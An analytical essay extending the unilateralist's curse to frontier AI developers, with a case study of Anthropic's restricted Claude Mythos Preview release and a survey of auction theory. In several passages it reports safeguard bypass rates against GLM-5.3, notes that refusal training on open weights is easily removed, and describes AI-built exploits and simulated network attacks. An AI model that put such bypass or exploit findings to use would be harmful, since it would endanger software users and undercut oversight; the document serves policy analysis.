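# Why the consequences of advancing AI depend on which developer takes the step

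## The unilateralist's curse and its assumption that the actor does not matter

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for a harmful step to go ahead when any one of many well-meaning actors can take it on their own estimate of its value. In the standard account, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue that a group can do harm too often even if nobody in it is selfish or biased. Ordinary mistakes about the step's value are enough if any one member can take it, however many others decide against it.

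"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" includes the introduction of rabbits to Australia among its historical cases. In the mid-nineteenth century, Australia had virtually no wild rabbits, though many people could have brought them there. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, decided that a few would do little harm and imported a dozen or two. Their descendants destroyed large swathes of farmland. In a hypothetical case, each of twenty nations can cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and sprays, which lowers the temperature for everyone.

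Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the argument but pointed out that institutions often keep the curse in check. A researcher who finds a promising but doubtful drug molecule can safely pass it on, because later trials should catch the side effects. Armstrong's exceptions were rare catastrophes, thinly regulated fields and new technologies, with future AI as the example that combined all three.

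In AI, a capability step means training, internally using or releasing a system clearly more capable than those before it. The actors who can take one are the frontier developers, meaning companies or state projects able to build systems at or near the current highest level of capability. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI as the developers with the most computing capacity in 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI also counts as frontier developers some with less computing power whose models compete globally, such as the leading Chinese labs. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on their safety practices, including Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China and Mistral in France. Probably not all nine could take the next step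 at any given time, and neither count includes state projects, so five to nine actors is a rough guess.

### The model

Suppose N actors all want what is best for the world. The step has a true value V*, which is positive if it makes the world better off and negative if it makes the world worse off. Each actor's estimate of V* equals V* plus a random error, independent of the other actors' errors. Each actor takes the step if their estimate is above zero, and one actor is enough for it to happen.

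Take a step that is in fact bad, so that V* is below zero. An actor goes wrong if its error is large enough to lift the estimate past zero, which means an error greater than −V*. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is no larger than x. One actor then holds back with probability F(−V*), all N hold back with probability F(−V*)^N, and the probability that somebody acts is

1 − F(−V*)^N

Bostrom and colleagues work this through with errors that follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation 1. If V* = −1, a lone actor takes the bad step about 16% of the time. With four actors the chance that someone takes it is about 50%, and with five it is 58%. The same formula gives the other figures here:

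| Number of actors | V* = −0.5 | V* = −1 | V* = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| 4 | 77% | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 84% | 58% | 11% |
| 9 | 96% | 79% | 19% |

So the curse is worst for steps that are bad but not obviously bad. With nine actors, someone will almost certainly take a mildly harmful step, but usually no one will take a step worth −2. As long as errors have no upper limit, though, adding actors pushes the probability that someone acts towards 1 for any bad step.

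The curse rarely prevents good steps. If V* = +1 and there are five actors, the step goes untaken only if all five badly underrate it, which happens about once in 10,000 cases. An actor who is too cautious does no damage because someone else will act, but nobody can correct the mistake of an actor who is too keen. The curse is therefore compatible with the finding that crowds judge well. The average of many estimates tends to be close to the truth, but here the highest estimate determines whether the step is taken, and it drifts further above the truth as the group grows.

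The model treats actors' errors as independent, which may overstate the risk from frontier developers, because they read much of the same research and may share the same blind spots. If they all made the identical error, nine actors would be no more dangerous than one, and the figure for V* = −1 would stay at 16%. The model also leaves out self-interest, which understates the risk, because companies have commercial reasons to act. A developer that goes ahead because the step is profitable adds a risk separate from the curse.

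### Three remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity." They argue that an actor who cares about the common good, and who knows that others could take or block the same step, should become less willing to take or block it alone, by just enough to offset the group's bias toward unilateral action. The principle doesn't specify how to do this, but they describe three ways.

The first is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. In the five-actor example with V* = −1, if the actors shared their estimates and acted on the average, the chance of taking the bad step would fall from 58% to about 1%. In practice, the actors may not know who the others are, and talking takes time. Sometimes disclosure is the dangerous step, as when scientists disagree about publishing how to make a virus spread through the air. People also often still disagree after seeing the same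 facts.

The second remedy is for each actor to adjust its own belief, much as a sensible bidder at an auction bids low because the winner tends to be whoever overrated the prize. The actor asks what the step is worth supposing that everyone else has decided against it, because its own decision changes the outcome only in that case. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, the actors start out regarding V* as equally likely to be good or bad (a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). A lone actor should then act on any estimate above zero. The best threshold rises to 0.54 with two actors and to 1 with four. In the two-actor case, an estimate of 0.54 justifies an expected value of only 0.27, because the evidence is noisy and deserves no more weight than the starting assumption of zero. Learning that the other actor's estimate fell below 0.54 lowers that value by 0.27,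 to zero. With four actors, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that someone takes a step worth −1 from 50% to about 9%. It also cuts the chance that someone takes a step worth +1, from nearly 100% to about 94%.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a later reply, examines how far this second remedy can go. It uses a simpler model in which each actor gets a favourable or unfavourable impression of the step. Rational altruists would not all follow their impressions, because an actor who imagines everyone else holding back must conclude that they all had unfavourable ones. But if everyone reasons this way and holds back, then holding back reveals nothing about anyone's impression, and each actor has grounds to trust its own again. The solution is for actors with favourable impressions to act only some of the time. Suppose there are 15 actors whose impressions are right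 75% of the time, and that acting wrongly and holding back wrongly are equally bad. Each actor with a favourable impression should then act about 15% of the time. Reasoning this way in isolation reduces the chance that a harmful step goes ahead to about 43%, compared with 99% if everyone simply follows their impression. A majority vote would reduce it to below 2%. The reasoning also requires a decent guess at how many other actors there are and how reliable they are, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people could usually carry it out.

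The third remedy is for each actor to keep its own opinion but let the group decide, which Bostrom and colleagues summarize as "comply in action, defy in thought." Even an arbitrary rule helps. If five actors agree that the tallest alone will decide, they become as safe as a single actor, and the chance of taking the step worth −1 falls from 58% to 16%. A majority vote lowers it to about 3%. If the actors can't vote, each can imagine how a vote would go and abide by the result. Actors can also defer to existing laws and customs, though national law helps little with a global step, because the most permissive country then determines whether the step is taken, just as the most optimistic actor would. American microbiologists did something close to deferring to the group in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 had agreed on safety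 guidelines.

Any such vote raises the question of who should take part. Limiting it to those able to take the step may bias the result by leaving out those who could have gained the ability but never tried because they thought the step was a bad idea. The same problem seems to apply to AI, where a company that avoided frontier development out of caution would have no vote. Bostrom and colleagues also see a case for excluding an actor who wants a vote but intends to go ahead whatever the outcome. They leave both questions open.

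Some historical cases count against the principle of conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, and most people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Many advances that people now celebrate also began with someone who ignored their peers. Bostrom and colleagues reply that such successes may be more memorable than the failures, and that earlier societies were often so deferential that encouraging people to act alone did some good. They accept that their principle could make things worse where people are still too deferential.

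The curse also works in reverse when one actor can block a good step. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council each have a veto, and a treaty that needs every signatory to ratify it fails if one refuses. In these cases, the most pessimistic estimate decides the outcome. The mathematics is the same with the signs reversed. If five actors must all consent to a step worth +1, at least one will refuse 58% of the time. An agreement among frontier developers to hold back would face this problem if it were binding only when all of them signed. The model is therefore a reason to avoid letting the most extreme estimate decide, whether it is optimistic or pessimistic, and not a general reason to do less.

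### One value for every actor

In the model, V* is a single number that stays the same whichever actor takes the step. When they set out the problem, Bostrom and colleagues say that the value of the initiative is "assumed to be independent of *who* undertakes" it. In the earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), the footnote to that sentence only clarifies the meaning of "the common good", without qualifying or defending the assumption. There they allow that the distribution of wellbeing may matter as well as the total, and that some initiatives may have value in themselves.

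*Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012), a technical addendum, makes the same assumption in its notation. It assigns each possible state of the world two payoffs, one if nobody acts and one if at least one actor does, regardless of which actor it is.

The assumption is roughly true for most of the original examples. Rabbits breed at the same rate whoever releases them, and a method for making a dangerous virus is equally useful to an attacker whichever scientist published it. The tallest-decides rule also relies on the assumption, since it would be a strange way to decide if some members of the group would carry out the step much better than others.

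Outside such cases the assumption looks weaker. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigns on behalf of AI systems that might have morally significant mental states, lists it among the conditions of the original model but argues that real campaigns would probably violate it, because organisations differ in reliability. The less reliable ones will more often launch campaigns they shouldn't, and will also make more mistakes in running them, so the damage is greater than the model predicts. A capability step seems at least as likely to violate the assumption, because after training a system, a developer still has to decide who can use it, how well to guard it against theft, and whether to release it.

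## What it means for the value of a step to depend on the developer

Dropping the assumption of one value for every actor takes one extra term. For a given capability step, the value to the world when developer i takes it becomes

V_i = C + A_i

The common value, C, is the same whichever developer takes the step, while the actor-dependent value, A_i, varies with the developer.

The consequences of the capability existing at all belong in C. Once a company has shown that a model can break into a corporate network unaided, its rivals know it can be done, and the company can't undo that however carefully it behaves afterwards. A_i covers the consequences of the developer's own conduct, including whom it lets use the model, how well it guards the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), and what it does with any time it has before others catch up.

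Adding 1 to C and subtracting 1 from every A_i would leave every total unchanged, so only the differences between developers' A_i values are meaningful. It is convenient to set A_i to zero for a developer with typical practices. C is then the value of the step when a typical developer takes it, and a positive A_i means that developer i's conduct is better than typical.

Suppose C = −0.5, in the units of the curse model. A careful developer with A_i = +1 does some good by taking the step (V_i = +0.5), while a careless one with A_i = −1 does harm (V_i = −1.5). Whether the step is harmful therefore depends on who takes it, and it does good exactly when the developer's A_i is greater than −C. If C were −3, both developers would do harm, though the careful one would do less.

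Conduct can matter more for some capabilities than for others even when the value is written as a sum, because A_i is specific to the step. It should be tiny for a model that writes slightly better poems and large for one that writes working cyberattacks.

### Four channels

Conduct affects the outcome most directly through safeguards on use. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can train it to refuse harmful requests, screen what users send, watch for suspicious patterns and ban accounts. Safeguards also get in the way of legitimate work. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models both effects for an open-weight release, in which anyone can download the weights. In the model, safeguards reduce casual misuse by a fraction δ and the value to defenders by a fraction f. A clumsy filter with a small δ and a large f could lower A_i.

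Most of these safeguards work only while the developer controls the model, so their value depends on the second channel, protection of the weights. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any monitoring. If a developer's safeguards are worth 1 while the weights are secure, and there is a 30% chance that someone steals the weights at the start, the expected value of the safeguards is about 0.7 at most.

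Release decisions are the third channel. A developer can keep a model for internal use, offer it to selected customers, sell access to everyone or publish the weights, and it can move through these stages quickly or slowly. Only publishing the weights is irreversible. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use, repair safeguards as people find ways around them, or withdraw the model. Training a model to refuse requests still helps a little, but anyone with the weights can often undo it easily. AISI also credits open weights with letting users keep their data private, adapt the model to their own tasks and rely on a version that no provider can change.

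The fourth channel is how a developer uses its lead over rivals. With a lead of several months, it can test the model and let others prepare, or start training a more capable successor. Rivals largely determine how long the lead lasts. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models in cyber capabilities by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A developer that uses its whole lead for testing and preparation may therefore gain only about half a year before a similar model is available to anyone.

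### What actor-dependent value is not

A_i may be the same for two developers even if they gain very different amounts from the same step. If one would earn twice as much as the other from an identical release, with identical effects on everybody else, the release has essentially the same value to the world. Commey separates private from social value by giving the laboratory its own objective, profit minus χ times the harm, where χ is the share of the harm that the laboratory counts against its profit. Social value includes all of the harm. A low χ affects A_i only if it leads the laboratory to behave worse.

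Developers can also disagree about the value of a step when that value doesn't depend on which of them takes it. In the curse model, the step has a single value, so if one developer estimates it at +1 and another at −1, at least one of them is wrong. Sharing evidence should bring their estimates closer. It would not remove a difference in A_i, because two perfectly informed developers could still guard their models differently.

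A developer with better judgment takes bad steps less often, but each one does the same damage. If the developer's errors in estimating a step's value had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, it would take a step worth −1 about 2% of the time instead of 16%, but the step would still be worth −1. The less reliable organisations in the essay on digital minds campaigns had both poor judgment and a low A_i. The two probably often go together, but a company could be good at forecasting and bad at security.

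V_i compares the world after the developer's step with a world in which nobody takes it. Counterfactual value instead compares the world after the step with what would have happened if this developer had held back. For example, a rival might have taken the same step three months later. A developer's step can therefore be harmful, with V_i below zero, and still leave the world better off than the rival's step would have.

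### Hard cases

Suppose two companies hold identical copies of the same weights. The model has the same capabilities at both, so any difference in value comes from A_i, the filters, security and choice of customers. Something similar can happen within one company. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. The public Fable version declines high-risk cybersecurity and life-science requests or hands them to other models, while the Mythos version relaxes those limits for vetted organisations. A_i therefore describes what a developer does with a model, and one company can have a different A_i for each way it offers the same weights.

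The same reasoning applies to a company that first sells access to a model through an interface and later publishes the weights. Publication changes the company's A_i, even though the model stays the same. A_i must then include what strangers do with the weights they download, since the company's decision gave them the means.

Keeping a model behind an interface doesn't always give the higher A_i. Commey notes that withholding delays only those who lack another route to the capability, and well-funded attackers may find one sooner than small defenders do. In Commey's analysis, each group waits a random time for a substitute, and a group with acquisition rate λ has one after t years with probability 1 − e^(−λt). The baseline rates, which are assumed rather than measured, are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year of withholding, about 61% of the attackers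 and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute. If the model were equally useful to both groups, publishing it at the start would therefore have helped the defenders more than the attackers.

Publishing the weights would also help casual attackers, who would gain almost the full benefit because they have few other ways to get these capabilities. Commey compared controlled access, early access for defenders, safeguarded open weights and nearly unrestricted open weights, and found that each was best under some assumptions. Open weights have helped defenders in practice. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach.

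The other extreme is a discovery that spreads at once, whoever makes it. An example would be a one-line change to training that halves the cost of a dangerous capability, and that every rival can work out within days of hearing that it exists. The first company's safeguards and security would make almost no difference, so A_i would be near zero for everyone and the original curse model would apply unchanged. Most capability steps lie between this case and one in which a single developer keeps control for years, so how fast others catch up matters a great deal.

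### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose language model, but it could find software flaws and write exploits (code that uses a flaw to break in) with little human help. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic made this decision because it expected other models to gain the same ability and wanted to give defenders a head start on malicious actors.

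The restricted programme was called Project Glasswing. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) lists twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The partners could use the model for defensive work on their own software and on open-source software, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Independent security researchers got no access, nor did firms in China and Russia, which Anthropic's terms already barred from all its models.

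On June 2 Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, which Space Daily's *Claude Fable 5 is the first Mythos-class AI released to the public* (2026) describes as the first Mythos-class model open to everyone. Only selected organisations therefore had access to a model of this class for about two months after the announcement, and for the several weeks before it when many partners were already using the model.

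To measure what the defenders did, Mosk compared the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May, with 267 Chinese firms that could not join. Relative to the Chinese firms, those with access more than doubled the number of flaws they publicly disclosed, an increase of about 36 per firm per month. They disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws and took no longer than before to fix flaws that others reported. Outside researchers also earn bounties for finding flaws. Those who had previously worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software, so some of the benefit may have reached firms without access.

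The share of the partners' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch. This is good evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, but weaker evidence that attacks became rarer. The number of exploited flaws did not change, and the share falls when disclosures double and exploitation stays level. Anthropic also chose the participants, and China has stricter disclosure rules, although Mosk found no sign that the rules changed around the launch.

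How soon others caught up depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, was two or three months ahead of that trend. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws into exploits, Mosk reports scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 21.4 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

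AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network with no active defenders gives another comparison. The figures for the first two models come from Mosk, and the rest come from TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

| Model | Access | Date | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Public, closed weights | February 2026 | 16 |
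| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organisations | April 2026 | 22 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open weights | June 2026 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | Open weights | Announced for late July 2026 | 17 |
| Leading US models in the Kimi K3 comparison | Closed weights | Later in 2026 | 28.5 |

By the time of the Kimi K3 test, four publicly available closed models had completed the whole attack. The best two succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts, while Mythos Preview had succeeded in three of ten. Publicly available closed models had caught up with Mythos Preview on this test, but the best open-weight models still lagged.

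Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.3 in August, four months after the Mythos Preview announcement. Fasano and colleagues say that similarly capable models "have now arrived", because GLM-5.3 can also build complete exploits on its own. They bypassed its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models, though Anthropic ran these tests on a competitor's model. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of six or seven months earlier, which was before Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 therefore probably had the same kind of ability as Mythos Preview, but at a slightly lower level.

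### Whether the delay bought much

Some critics think the head start achieved little because so few of the flaws were fixed. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's ledger of disclosures. Of the 26,153 findings that Anthropic had claimed by early September, 2,736 had reached the ledger and only 202 had a fix. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Garrity's count of fixes had reached 217 by November. Mosk's results differ because they cover flaws that the participating firms disclosed in their own products, usually together with a fix, and many of those need never appear in Anthropic's ledger. Large vendors seem to have used the head start well, while repairs elsewhere came slowly.

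Another doubt is whether Anthropic withheld anything that attackers lacked. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the whole thing a marketing stunt, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated yes and no*. Epoch AI found some support for the doubt when it comes to finding flaws. The startup AISLE says even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. In curl, a heavily checked code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Part of the surge in discoveries may reflect the extra money spent on searching. The doubt is much weaker for writing exploits, where Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview a clear advance. A user quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said it needed less detailed instructions than earlier models, which would also make it easier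 for unskilled attackers to use.

Even a finished fix may reach users too late. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes experiments in which GLM-5.3 worked backwards from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped in Firefox. With about $1,000 of computing, the model built an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who opened a web page. The attack worked against six recent Firefox releases. The head start therefore protects people only once they receive the update, and Mosk's data do not show whether they did.

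Commey's model gives a rough sense of how much this matters. A head start works if the chosen defenders have their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the model becomes public. If defenders finish at rate μ, attackers find substitutes at rate λ and the window lasts τ years, the probability of success is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With a window of four months, about the time between the Mythos Preview announcement and GLM-5.3, and Commey's baseline rate of 0.95 for attackers, the head start works about 65% of the time if defenders need three months on average and about 25% of the time if they need a year. With a year-long average, doubling the window to eight months raises the figure only to 37%. Slow repairs would waste much of even a long delay, and Anthropic could not control how quickly other organisations' software was repaired.

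## What auction theory says about private, common and mixed values

Economists studied a division much like V_i = C + A_i in auctions long before anyone applied it to AI. An object for sale may be worth the same to every bidder, or more to some than to others. How a sensible bidder should behave and who gets the object both depend on which is true. Later work added the possibility that losing bidders still care who won.

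### Private values

*Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (Vickrey, 1961) gave an early analysis of bidders whose values differ. *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding* (Milgrom and Weber, 1982) defines the private-values case as one in which each bidder knows what the object is worth to itself but not to the others. Wine that the buyer intends to drink roughly fits this definition.

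Suppose a bottle of wine is worth 10 to one bidder in a second-price auction, where the highest sealed bid wins but the winner pays the second-highest bid. The bidder should bid 10. Bidding less never reduces the price the bidder pays if it wins, and it might lose the wine to a rival who bid 9.5, when winning at that price would have left it 0.5 better off. Bidding 12 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between 10 and 12, and then the bidder pays more than the wine is worth to it. Each bidder therefore does best by bidding its own value, whatever the others do, so the wine goes to whoever values it most.

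In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so a bidder has to bid less than 10 to make any profit, which economists call bid shading. If five bidders have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, each should bid four-fifths of its value. With nine bidders the fraction rises to eight-ninths, because a low bid is more likely to lose when there are more rivals. The winner has no reason for regret in either auction, because learning that everyone else bid less doesn't change how much it expects to enjoy the wine.

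### A common value and the winner's curse

Suppose several oil companies bid for the right to drill on the same tract. The oil is worth about the same to all of them, but nobody knows how much there is, so each company makes its own estimate. Even if the estimates are right on average, the company with the highest estimate tends to win, and that estimate is usually too high. Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described this winner's curse in 1971 and blamed it for the oil industry's low profits on offshore tracts in the 1960s.

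Thaler (1988) suggests showing the effect to a class by auctioning a jar of coins. The average bid will probably be well below the value of the coins, but the winning bid will be above it.

Suppose five companies bid on a tract worth $100 million, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of $20 million. At least one company will overestimate the value about 97% of the time. The largest of the five errors averages 1.16 standard deviations, so the highest estimate averages about $123 million. If every company bid its own estimate in a first-price auction, the winner would lose about $23 million on average. In a second-price auction, it would pay about $110 million on average and lose about $10 million. With nine companies, the largest error averages 1.49 standard deviations, and the highest estimate averages about $130 million.

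Bidders should again shade their bids, but for a different reason. EconPort, a teaching site for economics, advises a bidder to assume that its estimate is the highest and to discount it accordingly, since it will probably win only if that is true. In the example with five companies, each would have to subtract about $23 million from its estimate to break even on average, and more to make a profit. Milgrom and Weber's exact rule for a second-price auction is that a bidder with estimate x should bid what the object would be worth on average if the highest rival estimate were also x.

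When the value is common, a bidder who beats twenty others has more reason to doubt its estimate than one who beats a single rival. Adding rivals can therefore make bidders more cautious, whereas it makes them bolder when values are private.

Bidders can also learn from each other in an ascending auction, where the price rises until only one bidder is left and those who remain can see when the others drop out. Milgrom and Weber show that this weakens the winner's curse. Bidders then compete harder, so when they are unsure of the object's value, an ascending auction generally brings the seller a higher price than a second-price auction. The seller also does best on average by always disclosing what it knows about the object, including bad news.

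The unilateralist's curse has the same statistical source as the winner's curse, but one difference is who bears the losses. An oil company that forgets to shade its bids loses its own money, so it has a strong reason to learn. When a developer wrongly takes a harmful step, other people may suffer most of the damage.

### Mixed values

Most auctions involve both private and common values. A collector may buy a painting for pleasure, a private value, but may also expect to resell it at a price that would be the same for any owner. The painting could also turn out to be a fake. Milgrom and Weber's general model covers such cases by letting each bidder's value depend on its own information, the other bidders' information and facts that no bidder knows. Purely private values and a purely common value are the two extremes of the model.

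Goeree and Offerman (2003), in *Competitive Bidding in Auctions with Private and Common Values*, analyse a model very close to C + A_i. Companies bid for a licence whose common value V depends on consumer demand. Bidder i has a private cost c_i of serving those consumers, so the licence is worth V − c_i to it, before the price it pays. V corresponds to C, and c_i to −A_i. Each bidder knows its own cost but has only a rough signal v_i of the common value, and V is the average of all the bidders' signals. With n bidders, the one with the largest v_i/n − c_i wins.

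The firm that would gain less from the licence can therefore win it. Suppose firm 1 has a cost of 2 and a signal of 10, while firm 2 has a cost of 4 and a signal of 16. The common value is the average of the signals, 13, so the licence would be worth 13 − 2 = 11 to firm 1 and 13 − 4 = 9 to firm 2. But firm 1 scores 10/2 − 2 = 3 and firm 2 scores 16/2 − 4 = 4, so firm 2 wins because it is more optimistic about demand. If the signals had been 12.5 for firm 1 and 13.5 for firm 2, with the same average, firm 1 would have won.

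Goeree and Offerman show that the lowest-cost bidder's chance of winning falls from 1 when there is no uncertainty about the common value to 1/n when that uncertainty dominates everything else. With n bidders, that is the same as picking the winner at random. More bidders and public information about the common value both make the result more efficient. In laboratory auctions reported in *Efficiency in Auctions with Private and Common Values*, some people fell for the winner's curse, but they weighed private and common-value information roughly as the theory predicts.

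Similarly, the developer that takes a capability step first may be the one with the most optimistic estimate of C, even if a rival has a much higher A_i. Extra developers would not necessarily help as extra bidders do. Goeree and Offerman's bidders give their own signal a weight of 1/n, so a single optimist matters less as the group grows. Actors in the unilateralist's curse who simply follow their own estimates don't reduce that weight as the group grows.

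### Small advantages

Klemperer (1997), in *Almost Common Value Auctions*, argues that a small private advantage can have a very large effect on the price in an ascending auction, and applies the idea to takeover battles and sales of radio spectrum. His example is the wallet game, a classroom exercise in which two players each look inside their own wallet and then bid for the combined contents of both.

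If the money is worth the same to both players, each should bid twice what is in its own wallet. With 0.6 in one wallet and 0.4 in the other, the bids are 1.2 and 0.8, so the player with 0.6 wins, pays 0.8 and receives the combined 1.0. If the prize is worth very slightly more to one player, that player will want to bid a little higher whenever the two bids would otherwise be equal. The other player then bids less, because beating the advantaged player at a given price now implies that the advantaged player's wallet holds less. In turn, the advantaged player can bid even more aggressively, because winning at a given price now implies that the other wallet holds more. In the equilibrium that theorists usually study, the advantaged player always wins and the other bids only what is in its own wallet, as if the rival's were empty. When the amounts in the wallets are spread evenly between 0 and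 1, the average price drops from 2/3 to 1/2, however small the advantage.

The result is fragile, though. Levin and Kagel (2003), in *Almost Common Values Auctions Revisited*, add more ordinary bidders to a second-price wallet game. If the advantaged bidder's own signal is worth a fraction ε extra to it and there are n ordinary bidders, with n at least 2, its bid exceeds an ordinary bidder's with the same signal by the ratio

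(n − 1)(1 + 2ε) / (n − 1 − 2ε)

For a 1% advantage, this is about 4% with two ordinary bidders and about 2% with eight. An ordinary bidder who might be tied with another ordinary bidder has less to fear from winning, so the spiral does not start.

Experiments don't show a dramatic effect from a small advantage either. Rose and Kagel (2006), in *Bidding in Almost Common Value Auctions*, found that advantaged bidders won 27% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and that the seller lost no significant revenue. In the published version, *Almost Common Value Auctions* (Rose and Kagel, 2008), experienced bidders with an advantage tended to bid as they would for a pure common value, then add the advantage. *Almost common value auctions and discontinuous equilibria* cites the absence of the effect in experiments as a reason to look for other equilibria in the two-player game. With five to nine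 frontier developers, a slight difference in A_i seems unlikely to have a large effect through this mechanism.

### When the losers care who wins

In all the models so far, a losing bidder gets zero, whoever wins. But a company can be harmed when a rival buys a valuable patent, and a country can be harmed far more when an enemy buys a nuclear weapon. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) adds these harms to the model. In the paper's notation, π_j is the object's value to buyer j, and α_ij is the harm to j if buyer i gets it. Everyone's payoff is zero if nobody gets it. Economists call this harm an identity-dependent externality, meaning a side effect on others that can vary with who causes it and who suffers it.

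If buyer j wins at price p, it gets π_j − p. If buyer i wins instead, j gets −α_ij. Winning is better for j as long as π_j − p is greater than −α_ij, so to keep the object from i, j will pay up to

π_j + α_ij

Suppose two buyers compete for an object in a second-price auction. The object is worth 1 to buyer 1, who would suffer a harm of 9 if buyer 2 got it, so buyer 1 should bid 10. It is worth 2 to buyer 2, who would suffer a harm of 7 if buyer 1 got it, so buyer 2 should bid 9. Buyer 1 wins, pays 9 and ends up with a payoff of −8. This is much worse for buyer 1 than no sale, but better than the −9 it would have got by losing.

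This looks a bit like the winner's curse, but nobody has made a mistake, because Jehiel and Moldovanu (1996), in *Strategic Nonparticipation*, assume that every buyer knows all the values and harms. Bidding less would not help buyer 1, because buyer 2 would then get the object.

With three or more buyers, the amount a bidder will pay for the object depends on who it expects would win otherwise. Jehiel and Moldovanu (2005) show in *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms* that the same auction can then have quite different outcomes. Suppose the object is worth 1 to each of three firms. Firms 1 and 2 would each lose 9 if the other got it, but only 3 if firm 3 did. Firm 3 would lose 5 if either of them got it. If firms 1 and 2 each expect to lose to the other, they will bid up to 10. If they expect firm 3 to win, they will bid at most 4, and firm 3, which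 would pay up to 6, gets the object for about 4.

A buyer may therefore do better by staying out if its presence would push another buyer into a bidding war. It may also want a third party to win. When the French food company BSN and Italy's Agnelli group fought for control of the mineral-water maker Perrier, BSN proposed a deal that would give Perrier to Nestlé, a powerful rival. According to a press report that Jehiel and Moldovanu cite, BSN's head feared the Agnellis more than Nestlé.

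Each buyer can also leave it to the others to block a dangerous rival. Suppose two established companies would each lose more from a newcomer's entry than the newcomer would pay to enter. Either could afford to outbid the newcomer, but each would prefer the other to do it. Jehiel and Moldovanu find that both may therefore hold back, and the newcomer sometimes wins.

### Being paid to sell to no one

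When the harms are large, the seller does best by keeping the object and charging every buyer for not selling it. In the example with two buyers, the seller can ask buyer 1 for 9 and buyer 2 for 7, and promise to sell to nobody if both pay. If one refuses, the seller will sell to the other. Neither payment exceeds the harm that buyer would suffer if the other won, so paying leaves each buyer no worse off than refusing.

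| Outcome | Buyer 1 | Buyer 2 | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sale and no payments | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second-price auction, which buyer 1 wins | −8 | −7 | 9 | −6 |
| Both buyers pay the seller to keep the object | −9 | −7 | 16 | 0 |

Jehiel and colleagues prove that this is the best the seller can do, apart from rounding, whenever each buyer would harm the others by winning more than the object is worth to it. The seller then charges each buyer for its "worst fear", an amount equal to the harm it would suffer if the rival it most dreads got the object. Nobody gets the object, which is the best outcome for the group, but the buyers are much poorer than if the seller had never existed.

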